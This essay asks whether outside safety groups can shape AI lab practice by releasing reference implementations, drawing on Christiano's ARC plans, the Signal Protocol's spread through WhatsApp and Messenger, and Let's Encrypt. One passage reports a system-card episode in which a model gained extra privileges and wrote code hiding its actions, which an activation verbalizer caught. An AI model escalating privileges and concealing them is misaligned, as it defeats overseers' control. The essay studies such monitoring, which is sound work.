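# Whether independent safety groups can set AI lab practice by building reference implementations

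## What a reference implementation is and how it can set practice

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. These companies, known in the field as labs, still decide most of what happens to a model before release, including how to train it to behave as intended, which tests to run and what safeguards to add. Many safety researchers work at nonprofits, universities or public institutes and cannot make a lab do anything. Some of them write papers and some lobby governments. Others build what they want labs to use, such as a program for testing models or a fully specified training method, and release it for free.

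In software engineering, a reference implementation is a working version of a design that others can follow. *Reference Implementation*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term more narrowly as an implementation of a standard that people treat as the definitive interpretation of that standard. Engineers use one to verify that the standard can be implemented, to check the tools that test other implementations, and to help find out whether different products will work together.

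The term "reference implementation" needs a wider meaning in AI safety, where formal standards are scarce and some methods aren't programs. Here it means working software, or a fully worked procedure, that its builders publish so that others can run it, copy it or check their own version against it. One example is Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made public in May 2024. A written procedure for deciding when a model has become too dangerous to release would also count if it specified the thresholds and steps.

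### Papers, standards and products

A research paper can show that something is possible but leave readers to build it. *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering. On the Challenges of Engineering Privacy ByDesign* (2020) counted 118 privacy papers at three leading security conferences from 2015 to 2019, of which 56, or 47%, came with code or some other artefact. A company that wanted to use an idea from one of the others had to write the program itself. Fully homomorphic encryption illustrates how far a method can be from practical use. In theory, it lets a cloud provider run a firm's calculations without decrypting the data. But *Privacy Engineering From Principles to Practice* (2024), by Pallas, Koerner and colleagues, reports that it usually brings enormous slowdowns and fits badly into firms' existing systems.

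A written standard is a document that sets requirements. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST approved in November 2001, specifies an algorithm for encrypting data, but someone has to write code that implements the algorithm before anyone can use it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of volunteers that develops internet standards, does not require working code before it publishes a standard, and *Improving Awareness of Running Code* (Sheffer and Farrel, 2016) notes that some published IETF specifications may never be implemented. Many other standards bodies require two or more independent implementations before they give final approval, according to NIST's *Supplemental Information for the Interagency Report on Strategic U.S. Government Engagement* (2015).

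Trying to build something is a good way to learn whether its description makes sense and whether anyone wants it enough to build it. Sheffer and Farrel warn, however, that code should never replace a clear specification. This is especially important for safety tools. Someone who copies a program without a specification cannot easily tell which features are essential and which are accidental.

Unlike a commercial product, a reference implementation does not have to satisfy customers, though some do. CPython, the reference implementation of the programming language Python, is also the version that most people run, whereas the reference encoder for MP3 audio usually does worse in listening tests than another encoder called LAME. WhatsApp is a product that uses the Signal Protocol, an encryption design that other companies can build into their own products.

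### The argument for building first

When a safety measure exists only on paper, a company can easily dismiss it by saying it would cost too much, slow everything down, or fail at scale. People who build reference implementations hope to remove these objections. If a working tool is public and cheap, the company can no longer call the measure impractical, and its staff, customers and regulators can ask for something specific instead of only asking the company to be more careful.

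Pallas and colleagues, a group of privacy researchers and practitioners, developed this hypothesis for data protection. They assume that companies often have little reason to protect privacy beyond what the law requires, because doing so costs money. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to build privacy into their systems but doesn't specify a technology. What a company must do depends on the state of the art, the risk and the cost, so a method that is expensive to install will bind almost nobody, however good it is. But if someone publishes a mature version, shows that it fits into ordinary systems with little work, and measures its running costs under realistic conditions, a company that leaves it out has to explain why, and a regulator may come to expect it. Pallas and colleagues call this "obligation through implementation".

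The paper argues that a tool is easy to adopt when it comes as a library or package that works with the software firms already use, developers can add it with few changes to existing code, and someone has measured how much it slows the system down. It criticizes papers on new privacy methods for rarely discussing these points. The scheme is attractive because the tool raises what the law requires without new legislation. But this depends on there being a law whose demands move with the state of the art, and the paper gives no example of a regulator following this reasoning.

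In AI safety, the worry about cost is called the alignment tax. The *alignment tax* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it. A reference implementation mostly reduces it. Its builders pay for the development work once, and every lab that uses the result saves that amount. Each lab still bears the ongoing costs, such as extra computing time or a model that turns down more requests.

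In 2021, after several years at OpenAI, Christiano was setting up the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer thread he ran from 30 April to 1 May that year, he explained how he expected ARC's work to do good. ARC would look for an algorithm that worked well in practice, that labs could adopt immediately, and that would leave everyone better placed for harder alignment problems later. If ARC found one, he was "reasonably optimistic" that labs would adopt it. ARC would describe the method publicly, talk to people inside the labs, advise those putting pressure on labs about what exactly to ask for, and consult for labs that wanted help building it.

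In the longer term, he hoped that ARC could give well-justified advice about which algorithms to use and whether to deploy a model. Labs that cared about alignment could follow it. Labs that wanted to look responsible to employees, funders, competitors or civil society might follow it too, if doing so was a clear sign of best practice.

So the two accounts rely on different pressures. Pallas and colleagues' account requires a regulator with a flexible law and the will to enforce it. Christiano's requires someone whose opinion the lab cares about, which is easier to arrange, but a lab can also more easily satisfy that person by only appearing to comply.

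Christiano was not sure that ARC would have anything to offer. He gave about even odds of developing an algorithm that looks, on paper, as if it should just work for powerful systems, and thought that most people around him were less hopeful. He argued that even if adoption proved hard, the field would benefit from a proposal that its members agreed on and could press for. Asked to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct and to say why, he gave a best guess that began with people not even deploying best practices. On that view, a good method can exist and still make no difference. One of the two pieces of work he was proudest of was making it practical to train models on human feedback and getting colleagues at OpenAI excited about it. That is some evidence that a determined researcher can change a lab's methods, but not that an outsider can.

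### How far adoption goes, and what survives it

When people report that industry has adopted a design, they can mean very different things. Four levels of uptake are worth keeping apart:

1. Others copy the idea and write their own version.
2. Others use the code or the method itself.
3. The design is on by default, so it works for people who never touch the settings.
4. A rule requires it, such as a law, a regulator's order or a condition in a contract.

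A design need not pass through these in order. A company can copy an idea and turn it on for every user without using the original code, and a rule can require something that hardly anyone has tried. NIST observes that IETF standards become relevant through adoption, not government mandate, and that when standards compete to solve the same problem, use determines which one prevails. US federal agencies, however, often write voluntary standards into their regulations and purchasing requirements. A company that wants to sell to the government may therefore have to meet a standard that no law imposes on other companies.

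Three outcomes recur for a design as a whole. It *spreads* when several organisations beyond its builder adopt it. It *stalls* when a working version stays available but few of the organisations it was meant for use it. It is *diluted* when companies adopt it but drop or weaken a property that the builders thought essential. A design can be diluted and spread at the same time, and it may have to be diluted in order to spread.

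People disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Pallas and colleagues think that privacy researchers insist on perfection too often. Their example is software that lets a program read personal data only for the purpose for which the company collected it. Researchers have built this control deep into the database, where it is hard to bypass, but such databases do not fit the way companies write software. A version built into the application fits much better, though a hostile developer inside the company could bypass it. Pallas and colleagues would often accept the weaker version, because the alternative may be no control at all and because the law requires companies to reduce risks, not eliminate them.

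This is persuasive when the danger is carelessness. It is much less persuasive when the tool exists to restrain the company that installs it, because its builders meant it to guard against hostile insiders. Outside testing of AI models has the same difficulty. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) treats the outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in before releasing models as an early example for others to build on, but warns that a company that commissions such work chooses the assessment and controls its terms. A lab could use an outside group's test exactly as published and still lose the independence that outside testing was meant to provide.

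Even when labs adopt a method without weakening it, the results can be disappointing. If the method slows down its users and only careful labs adopt it, careless labs gain an advantage.

### Who caused the adoption

When a lab uses a design that outsiders built, the outsiders may have changed what the lab did, or they may only have saved it a few months on something similar it was about to build. Resolving this attribution problem requires asking, in each case, who made the decision, what the lab would have done otherwise, and how much of the difference the outsiders caused.

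A 2026 forum post, *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, makes a hopeful case that is hard to settle for this reason. It draws on the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, the document in which the lab reports the model's tests and safeguards. To look for misbehaviour, Anthropic had used activation verbalizers, tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text. In one episode, the model gained privileges beyond those it started with and wrote code that hid what it had done. The verbalizer's text for that code included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection", but the model's own written reasoning did not mention avoiding detection. The post concedes that such tools can also produce false text.

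The post traces the verbalizers to a paper on "activation oracles" from 17 December 2025, which came out of MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers. From this and similar work, it concludes that the right outside technique can reach the most advanced models within weeks. But it also says that many of the researchers involved collaborated with labs or later joined them, so they may not have been outsiders. The post offers no evidence of what Anthropic, which has its own team working on reading models' internals, would have built without the paper. The paper may have led Anthropic to build the tool, or to build it sooner, or it may only have come out first.

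Influence can also run from the lab to the nonprofit. Anthropic released Petri, an open set of alignment tests, in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry would see the results as neutral. Anyone who saw only that a lab now relies on a nonprofit's tool would credit the nonprofit with a practice that the lab began.

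When a new design and a threat of regulation arrive at about the same time, the design's builders can easily get credit that belongs to the regulator. In the early 1990s, according to NIST, the US Federal Communications Commission gave industry a deadline to produce a standard for high-definition television and show that it was viable, or the commission would develop one itself. Companies then quickly agreed on a digital specification, set up a testing facility and demonstrated working equipment.

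We can test the hypothesis against eight cases. Five come from security and privacy, where nonprofits, academics and advocates have been offering designs to industry long enough for us to see what became of them. Three come from AI, where the record is shorter but the adopters are the labs themselves. Famous successes are over-represented because a design that nobody adopted seldom leaves much of a history, so the share of successes among these cases is a poor guide to the next tool's odds.

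## The Signal Protocol in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram

Most messaging services encrypt messages in transit to the company's servers and in storage, but the company holds the keys and can read them. As Gioino reports in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (2026), TikTok works this way, and its trained staff can open users' messages for safety investigations or to comply with the law. With end-to-end encryption, the phones at each end create and keep the keys, so the company passes on messages it cannot read. Meta's *Building end-to-end security for Messenger* (2023) adds a second aim, that nobody, including Meta, should be able to forge a message from someone else.

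The first of the five security and privacy cases is the Signal Protocol, a design for this kind of encryption by Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin. Marlinspike founded Open Whisper Systems, the San Francisco group behind the free messaging app Signal. The group had three full-time staff in 2016, according to The Intercept. By then more than a billion people were using the protocol, nearly all of them through WhatsApp.

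Two older designs had each solved part of the problem. PGP, used mostly for email, relied on long-lived keys that users had to manage themselves, and anyone who stole a key could read old messages. OTR, which began as a research project at Berkeley in 2002, used new keys for each conversation, but both people had to be online at the same time. Ian Goldberg, one of OTR's developers, gave an interview for Ermoshina and Musiani's *Standardising by running code* (2019), a study of encrypted messaging. He said Signal's developers basically took OTR and added what it needed to work when one person is offline.

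### How two phones agree on a key

The protocol relies on Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Each person has a private key and a matching public key. If Alice combines her private key with Bob's public key, and Bob combines his private key with Alice's public key, they get the same secret number. Someone who has seen only the two public keys cannot feasibly work it out.

This is simple if both phones are on. If Bob's is off, Alice needs a public key of his that is already waiting for her, so Bob's phone uploads a supply in advance. These are called prekeys. Marlinspike and Perrin (2016), in *The X3DH Key Agreement Protocol*, set out the steps:

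1. Bob's phone uploads a long-term identity key (IK_B), a signed prekey (SPK_B) that it replaces every week or month, and a batch of one-time prekeys (OPK_B). It signs the signed prekey with the identity key.
2. When Alice wants to write to Bob, her phone fetches one key of each kind. The server deletes the one-time prekey so that nobody else receives it. Alice's phone checks the signature and stops if it is wrong.
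3. Alice's phone creates a temporary key pair (EK_A) and combines it, and her own identity key (IK_A), with Bob's keys. It then runs the four results through a key derivation function (KDF), which turns them into one shared key, SK:

```
DH1 = DH(IK_A, SPK_B)
DH2 = DH(EK_A, IK_B)
DH3 = DH(EK_A, SPK_B)
DH4 = DH(EK_A, OPK_B)
SK  = KDF(DH1 || DH2 || DH3 || DH4)
```

4. Her phone deletes the temporary private key and the four results. It sends Bob her two public keys, a note of which prekeys she used, and a first encrypted message.
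5. When Bob's phone comes online, it does the same calculations with its own private keys, gets the same SK and decrypts the message. It then deletes the private half of the one-time prekey.

DH1 and DH2 use the identity keys, so they tie the conversation to Alice and Bob. DH3 and DH4 use keys that the phones later delete, so someone who steals Bob's identity key after that still cannot recover SK. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. If the server has run out of one-time prekeys, Alice's phone leaves out DH4, and the protection is weaker until Bob's phone replaces his signed prekey and deletes the old one.

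Alice still has to know that the identity key she received is Bob's, because a malicious server could have sent her a different one. She and Bob can check by comparing the codes on their screens. If the codes match, the worst the server can do is block their messages or withhold one-time prekeys. But few people do this check correctly. Ermoshina and Musiani cite usability studies in which even highly skilled users got it wrong.

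### One exchange, and what a thief could read

The phones use SK only as a starting point, because if they encrypted every message with it, anyone who stole it could read the whole conversation. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) describes how the phones then change keys with every message. A ratchet is a mechanism that turns only one way, and the protocol combines two of them.

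For each message, the symmetric-key ratchet puts the current chain key through a one-way function that produces a message key and a new chain key. The phone then deletes the old chain key. Because the function can't be reversed, someone who steals a chain key can decrypt all later messages in that chain but no earlier ones. The Diffie-Hellman ratchet limits this damage by using new random keys to start a new chain whenever the other person replies.

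Suppose Alice sends a message, A1, Bob replies with B1, and Alice answers with A2.

1. For A1, Alice's phone creates a ratchet key pair, a1, and combines it with Bob's signed prekey. It mixes the result with SK to get a root key and a first chain key, which gives the message key for A1. It encrypts A1, attaches the public half of a1, and deletes the message key and the old chain key.
2. Bob's phone uses the public half of a1 to reach the same message key and decrypt A1. It then creates its own pair, b1, combines it with a1 to start a new chain, and sends B1 with the public half of b1 attached.
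3. Alice's phone combines a1 with b1 to decrypt B1. It replaces a1 with a new pair, a2, combines that with b1 to start another chain, and sends A2.

Now suppose a thief has been recording the encrypted traffic and manages to copy keys from Alice's phone just after she sends A1.

| What the thief copies | What the thief can read | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Only the message key for A1, before the phone deletes it | A1 | Every other message |
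| All the keys for the conversation, just after A1 | B1, anything else Alice sends before B1 arrives, and anything else Bob sends before A2 arrives | A1, A2, and everything either of them sends after Bob receives A2 |
| Only Alice's identity private key | Nothing already sent, but the thief can pose as Alice in new conversations | Old messages and the current conversation |

The thief can read B1 because Bob encrypted it using a1, and the thief has the private half of a1. The thief can't read A2 because Alice's phone created a2 after the theft, and the thief never had the private half of b1.

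This recovery works only against a thief who only listens. Perrin and colleagues warn that an attacker who also interferes with the traffic can substitute keys and stay in the conversation indefinitely. Nor does it protect against someone who unlocks the phone and reads the messages stored on it, or who records traffic now and decrypts it later with a quantum computer. Signal addresses the quantum threat with a newer initial key agreement, specified in *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol*, and a "Triple Ratchet" that runs a quantum-resistant ratchet beside the original one, so that an attacker would have to break both.

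### WhatsApp turns it on for everyone

On 18 November 2014, Marlinspike announced a partnership with WhatsApp, which Facebook (now Meta) owned. He reported in *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* (moxie0, 2014) that the two teams had already worked together for half a year. The newest Android version of WhatsApp encrypted text messages between individuals, but not yet group chats, photos or video. The aim from the start was to encrypt everything by default.

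WhatsApp's integration of the Signal Protocol took until 5 April 2016. It covered seven phone platforms, including old Nokia and BlackBerry systems, as well as group chats, attachments and voice calls (moxie0, 2016, *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete*). Once a WhatsApp client detected that a contact could receive encrypted messages, it stopped sending that person unencrypted ones. Otherwise, an attacker could have made the client switch encryption off.

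Encryption was on by default, which is level three of uptake, so users did not have to choose anything or learn what a key was. The protocol's designers helped directly.

It is harder to say how much of this was the outsiders' doing. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013, American companies in particular wanted to win back their users' trust, so WhatsApp had a reason to encrypt messages whether or not Open Whisper Systems existed. Marlinspike gave much of the credit to Brian Acton, one of WhatsApp's founders, and its engineers, but his posts don't indicate what they would have built without him. The evidence is better for Messenger, Facebook's other messaging app.

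### How Messenger got the same code

Alec Muffett was the lead engineer for adding end-to-end encryption to Messenger in 2015 and 2016. He recalls in *On the Pros and Cons of the Signal Protocol* that David Marcus, the executive in charge of Messenger, felt pressure to match Telegram, a rival app with an optional encrypted mode. WhatsApp was also about to encrypt everything by default, which would make Messenger look worse. Marcus wanted an optional mode like Telegram's, mainly for marketing.

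Muffett worked for a company-wide security team, not for Marcus, and his boss had suggested that he see whether he could encrypt Messenger. He and a couple of experienced engineers added code until Messenger's product managers demanded to know what they were doing. He had hoped for that reaction because it got him talking to the right people, and the company put him in charge of the engineering.

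Marcus then wanted Facebook to write its own cryptography because he thought it would be quicker. Muffett, who had spent more than twenty years telling people never to do that, refused and was ready to fight a vice president over it. His team adopted the code and library WhatsApp already used and brought in people from Signal to advise. Senior managers kept complaining of unnecessary complexity, and Muffett spent many late calls shielding his colleagues from them.

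This is one engineer's recollection, years later, of an argument he won, and Marcus might tell it differently. But it is specific about who wanted what, which is rare in this kind of history. If Muffett is right, Messenger would have had some encrypted mode in 2016 anyway, because of Telegram, and the outsiders improved its quality. Messenger was about to write its own cryptography, as Telegram had, and researchers later found a number of bugs in Telegram's.

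A good public code library was not enough to prevent that. Someone inside the company had to know why it was better and insist on it. It helped that a sister company had already run the same code at enormous scale, which made it hard to argue that the code might not work in a real product. This is close to the mechanism that Pallas and colleagues hoped for in data protection, except that an engineer applied the pressure and no regulator was involved.

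Messenger's encrypted mode, Secret Conversations, launched in 2016, and users had to switch it on. Google made the same choice for Allo, a messaging app it announced in May that year, which used the Signal Protocol only in an "incognito mode". A Google spokesperson told The Intercept that the app's machine learning features, which suggested replies, needed to read the messages. Encrypting every chat would have meant giving up a feature Google wanted to promote, and no improvement to the protocol could have changed that.

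Messenger began to encrypt personal one-to-one chats by default on 6 December 2023, seven years after it introduced Secret Conversations. The work in between shows how much a reference implementation can leave for the adopter to build. Messenger's users expected to log in on any device with a password and find their old messages, so Meta designed a new system, Labyrinth, that stores message history on Meta's servers, encrypted with keys that only the user controls. Meta also had to make encryption work on the Facebook website and rebuild features that had relied on servers reading messages, including sticker search, which needed new privacy technology.

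Fight for the Future's *Meta finally listens to security and rights experts* (2023) attributes the change partly to its own Make DMs Safe campaign, and Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee welcomes Meta end-to-end encryption roll-out for Messenger* (2023) points to a human rights assessment Meta had commissioned. Meta says the project began in earnest after Mark Zuckerberg set out his plans for it in 2019. Outside pressure may have kept Meta working on the project through four difficult years, but there is little evidence either way.

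### A standard without a standards body

Ermoshina and Musiani studied how the protocol became dominant without a standards body's approval. They did 52 interviews between autumn 2016 and spring 2017, and their article draws mainly on six with developers of Signal-based apps. They chose most of the developers through personal contacts, so these are the views of a fairly close-knit group.

The study describes this as de facto standardisation, in which a design works, other developers reuse and adapt it, and it becomes the norm through use. By the time of the study, a new messaging app was expected to have forward secrecy because Signal and WhatsApp had it. Some developers wrote their own versions of the design. Matrix, a system that lets separately run chat servers exchange messages, wrote a library that its *Olm* document describes as an implementation of the double ratchet. Another version,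 OMEMO, brought parts of the design to several smaller apps.

The developers had little enthusiasm for formal standards. Michael Rogers, who led work on an app called Briar, thought that the IETF had become slower, more adversarial and more corporate. Matthew Hodgson of Matrix wanted his own protocol to mature before he handed it to a standards organisation. Most preferred to build first and standardise later, if at all. (The protocol behind Let's Encrypt's automatic web certificates, ACME, did go through the IETF.)

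Open Whisper Systems also had a financial reason not to publish a specification. It released its code under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone use a program if they publish the source code of whatever they build with it. Large companies did not want to do that. According to Chris Ballinger, a developer of the app ChatSecure, Facebook, Google and WhatsApp paid for separate licences. Without a specification, anyone who wanted to write a compatible program had to read Signal's code, and Marlinspike could then argue that the program was a derivative work under his copyright.

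Ermoshina and Musiani conclude that Open Whisper Systems deliberately withheld complete specifications as part of its business model. Their evidence comes largely from developers at other projects, who had reasons to resent it. But The Intercept reported in 2016 that the group ran entirely on grants and donations. Neither account gives figures for licence income. The interviews also suggest motives that were less commercial, such as keeping the freedom to fix the protocol quickly and preventing bad copies.

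The sharpest dispute was with Wire, a messaging app by former Skype developers that used its own variant of the protocol. The study includes only Wire's side. Alan Duric, Wire's chief technology officer, recalled offering Marlinspike a good fee to review Wire's version. He said Marlinspike asked for 1.5 million (Duric named no currency) to help with the implementation, and later threatened to sue. Wire sued over the threat. Both sides then dropped their claims, and Wire kept using its variant.

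In *X3DH*, Perrin (2016) announced the specification of the protocol's initial key agreement on 4 November 2016, seven months after WhatsApp had finished adopting the protocol. Hodgson thought that pressure from developers like him had helped to bring about the specification. WhatsApp, the biggest adopter, never needed it because the company had the code and access to the people who wrote it. The specification was needed by small projects, which had neither money nor that access. Sheffer and Farrel's warning against letting code replace a specification applies here, though ignoring it didn't stop the protocol from spreading.

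Knodel (2025) explains in *A Playbook for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging Interoperability* that the EU's Digital Markets Act obliges WhatsApp to exchange messages with competing services that ask. WhatsApp sets the technical terms and plans to use the Signal Protocol to encrypt users' content. Meta said in March 2024 that it would also accept a compatible protocol if the other service could show that protocol was equally secure. A competitor that wants to reach WhatsApp's users therefore has to use the Signal Protocol or match it, although no legislator or standards body chose it.

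### What WhatsApp left behind

End-to-end encryption hides the content of messages but not their metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when. In 2016, The Intercept compared Signal with WhatsApp and found that their users had quite different privacy, even though both apps used the same protocol. WhatsApp's privacy policy allowed it to keep the times of messages and the phone numbers involved, although a spokesperson said it did not normally keep such logs. WhatsApp also retained users' contact lists and, by default, let phones copy chats to Apple's or Google's cloud, where end-to-end encryption no longer protected them.

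Signal's servers recorded only the day each user had last connected. The app scrambled the phone numbers in a user's contact list before sending them to the server, which matched them and then discarded them. The app also kept messages out of cloud backups, so people who lost their phones lost their chat history, which many of WhatsApp's billion users would probably have hated.

The protocol did not require WhatsApp to copy any of these habits. WhatsApp fully adopted the library's encryption of messages between phones, but the rest of Signal's privacy came from how Open Whisper Systems ran its app and servers, and using the library did not commit other companies to doing the same. Builders who care about such properties have to put them into the code or the licence, or accept that adopters may drop them. Encryption by default was also left to adopters, and WhatsApp chose it while Messenger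 and Allo at first did not.

### Instagram's reversal

Instagram, which Meta also owns, introduced optional end-to-end encryption in 2023. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would remove the option, and did so on 8 May. According to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*, Instagram can now access the content of direct messages, including images and voice notes. Meta advised people who wanted encryption to use WhatsApp.

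Meta's stated reason was that "very few people were opting in". Sifaoui (2026) replies in *Built to fail* that this was predictable. The feature was off by default and available only in some regions, so low use is weak evidence of how many people wanted it. The Global Encryption Coalition, whose steering committee includes Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that Meta should have responded by making encryption the default.

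The contrast with WhatsApp partly supports them. Meta encrypts WhatsApp for everyone, and Sifaoui argues that removing encryption there would be technically difficult and politically impossible. An optional feature lacks a large group of users who would notice its removal. Yet WhatsApp's figures don't show what people want either, since its users never had to choose. Optional encryption can also become the default, as it did on Messenger after seven years. The default version took its handling of multiple devices from Secret Conversations, the optional version.

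There is also a serious case against encrypting these messages at all. Platforms scan messages for images of child sexual abuse and report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. End-to-end encryption prevents that scanning on the company's servers. Sifaoui cites internal Meta documents from a lawsuit New Mexico brought against the company. In them, Meta projected that default encryption could reduce its abuse reports by about 65%. One reason TikTok gives for not offering end-to-end encryption is that its absence makes the platform unattractive to people who want to share illegal material.

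Brian Long, whose company trains organisations to resist AI-powered scams, made a similar argument about fraud to Gioino, saying that safety teams that can see messages can warn people before they lose money. He also pointed to the Take It Down Act, a US law that gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, eleven days after Instagram's change. Sifaoui notes the timing but has no proof that it was deliberate. She also suggests a commercial motive, because Meta disclosed in December 2025 that it might use people's conversations with its AI tools to inform advertising.

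Safety is a strong argument against default encryption on a platform where adults can easily find and contact children, but it is a weaker explanation for what Meta did in May. If very few people had switched encryption on, removing it gave the safety teams very few extra messages to check. The gain would be large only if abusers and scammers were much more likely than others to opt in. That is plausible, but Meta's statement included no figures on it.

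### Messaging Layer Security and Google Messages

The Signal Protocol now competes with Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an IETF standard designed for group chats. The early Signal Protocol handled each group chat as a collection of one-to-one conversations. MLS draws on lessons from the double ratchet, and Meta helped design it. In January 2025, Knodel described adoption of MLS as slow.

Muffett doubted that MLS would replace the Signal Protocol. He expected Signal's design to become too cumbersome one day, probably because of group chats, but was "pretty sure" that a committee would not produce its successor. So far he has been right about WhatsApp and Messenger, which still use the Signal Protocol. But on 11 May 2026, three days after Instagram dropped encryption, Apple and Google began to introduce MLS in the apps that hundreds of millions of people use for texting.

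The change concerns Rich Communication Services (RCS), the phone industry's replacement for SMS. Google Messages had encrypted chats between Android phones for years (Weber, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*, 2026), but not chats with iPhones. Klosowski (2026) reports in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats* that the new version encrypts conversations between Google Messages and Apple's Messages app by default if the phone carrier supports it. Apple labelled the feature a beta at launch. RCS also has some of the gaps that WhatsApp had. EFF, the digital rights group that published Klosowski's post, expects companies to keep collecting metadata, and iPhone users' cloud backups may be unencrypted unless they turn on an extra setting.

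MLS and the RCS specification are open, but outsiders still can't easily use them. *Survey reveals users overwhelmingly want RCS to work beyond Google Messages* (Walker, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that Google Messages was still the only Android app to support RCS. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, has built an encrypted RCS app that works with both Google Messages and iPhones. *GrapheneOS just built its own RCS messaging app* (Sharma, 2026) describes it as a proof of concept that will effectively be available only on GrapheneOS and will still depend on Google's Play software in its first release.

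## Let's Encrypt and automatic web certificates

The Signal Protocol reached a billion people because WhatsApp decided to install it. The builders of Let's Encrypt, the second security case, thought few small websites used encryption because the certificates it requires were expensive and awkward to install. They became a supplier themselves and gave certificates away, rather than wait for the companies that sold certificates to adopt a better method.

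### What a certificate does

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, prevents anyone between a browser and a website from reading or altering the pages. The browser must also check that it has reached the right site, because encryption does not protect a user who has connected to an impostor. It does this using the site's certificate, a file that links the site's domain name to its public key. An organisation called a certificate authority checks that link and digitally signs the certificate. The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which authorities to trust and ship those authorities' "root" certificates with their software. If a site's certificate does not trace back to one of these roots, the browser shows a warning.

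Browsers and web servers had supported HTTPS for years, yet in 2015 between 55% and 70% of page loads were still unencrypted. The founders of Let's Encrypt blamed the certificates. *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reported that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate in 2015, with prices ranging from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec. Another authority, StartCom, gave free certificates to non-commercial sites but charged to revoke them, which became a problem in 2014 when the Heartbleed bug forced many sites to revoke theirs.

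The work also put people off. A site's owner had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove by hand that they controlled the domain, wait, sometimes for days, and then reconfigure the server. Even administrators who already had a certificate often needed more than an hour to install it, and they had to repeat the job every year or so. In 2013, Zakir Durumeric, one of the paper's authors, and other colleagues found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured. About a fifth of trusted certificates expired before anyone renewed them. A bank could pay someone to do this work, but the owner of a blog or a small shop usually preferred to spend the money on other things.

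### Becoming an authority

Two groups were working on the problem in 2012. One, led by Alex Halderman at the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley at EFF, was designing a protocol to issue and renew certificates automatically. The other, led by Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was planning a free authority. They joined forces in May 2013 and founded a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run what became Let's Encrypt. (ISRG also runs Divvi Up, a service for private measurement.)

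Let's Encrypt's founders wanted nearly the whole web to use HTTPS within about five years. *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025), a Let's Encrypt conference talk, presents creating a new authority as the only feasible way to do that. The existing authorities had little reason to help, since free certificates would have undercut the ones they sold. Competition from Let's Encrypt did not lower their prices. By 2019, the average price of a certificate at five of them had risen slightly, to about $185.

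Even if browser makers accept a new certificate authority's root quickly, people keep old phones and computers for years, and those devices don't have the new root. ISRG looked into buying a root that devices already trusted, at an estimated $1 million to $8 million, and made a few offers but didn't complete a purchase. In October 2014 it signed an agreement with IdenTrust, an authority that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted. IdenTrust added its own signature, called a cross-signature, to the certificate that Let's Encrypt would use to sign others. Any browser that trusted IdenTrust would then also trust Let's Encrypt, without an update.

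Let's Encrypt issued its first trusted certificate on 14 September 2015 and opened to the public on 3 December, but the last of the major browser and platform makers did not accept ISRG's own root until August 2018. ISRG (2025) admits that it could not have launched without IdenTrust, which had no precedent for such an arrangement and little reason to listen to the proposal. The plan to bypass the existing authorities therefore needed one of them to cooperate. It also helped that the founders, though outsiders to the certificate business, were very well connected. Several worked for a browser maker, and the first sponsors were Mozilla, EFF, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust.

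### How ACME works

The protocol that automates the process is called ACME, for Automated Certificate Management Environment. Suppose Alice runs a website at example.org. She installs an ACME client, a program that talks to the authority for her, and it goes through these steps:

1. **Account.** The client creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with the authority. It signs its later requests with the private key, so Alice needs no password.
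2. **Order.** The client asks for a certificate for example.org.
3. **Challenge.** The authority generates a random token and lists the ways in which the client can prove control of the domain. The client can put a file containing the token at an agreed address on the website, add a record to the domain's entry in the domain name system (DNS), or set up the server to answer a special kind of encrypted connection.
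4. **Proof.** The client puts the file in place and tells the authority, which fetches it. Someone who does not control example.org should not be able to put the file there.
5. **Issue.** The client sends a formal signing request with the website's public key. The authority signs a certificate and returns it.
6. **Renewal.** ACME has no separate procedure for this. Before the certificate expires, the client simply asks for a new one.

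The "should not" in the fourth step does not always hold. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén showed that one type of challenge was unsafe at many hosting companies, where thousands of sites share a server. Let's Encrypt had assumed that these companies stopped customers from uploading certificates for domains they didn't own, but many did not. Let's Encrypt disabled the challenge at once and later replaced it. An attacker who can redirect internet traffic between the authority and the site can still fake the proof. In 2019, Let's Encrypt was experimenting with checks from several points on the network to make this harder.

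ISRG built its preferences into the service. Its staff cannot issue a certificate by hand, even for themselves, which removes a common source of mistakes at other authorities. It also limited certificates to 90 days when others lasted a year or more. Few people want to renew by hand every quarter, so the limit pushed users towards automation, though manual renewal remained possible. ISRG had this control because it ran the service as well as designing the protocol, whereas Open Whisper Systems had no such control over how WhatsApp ran its servers.

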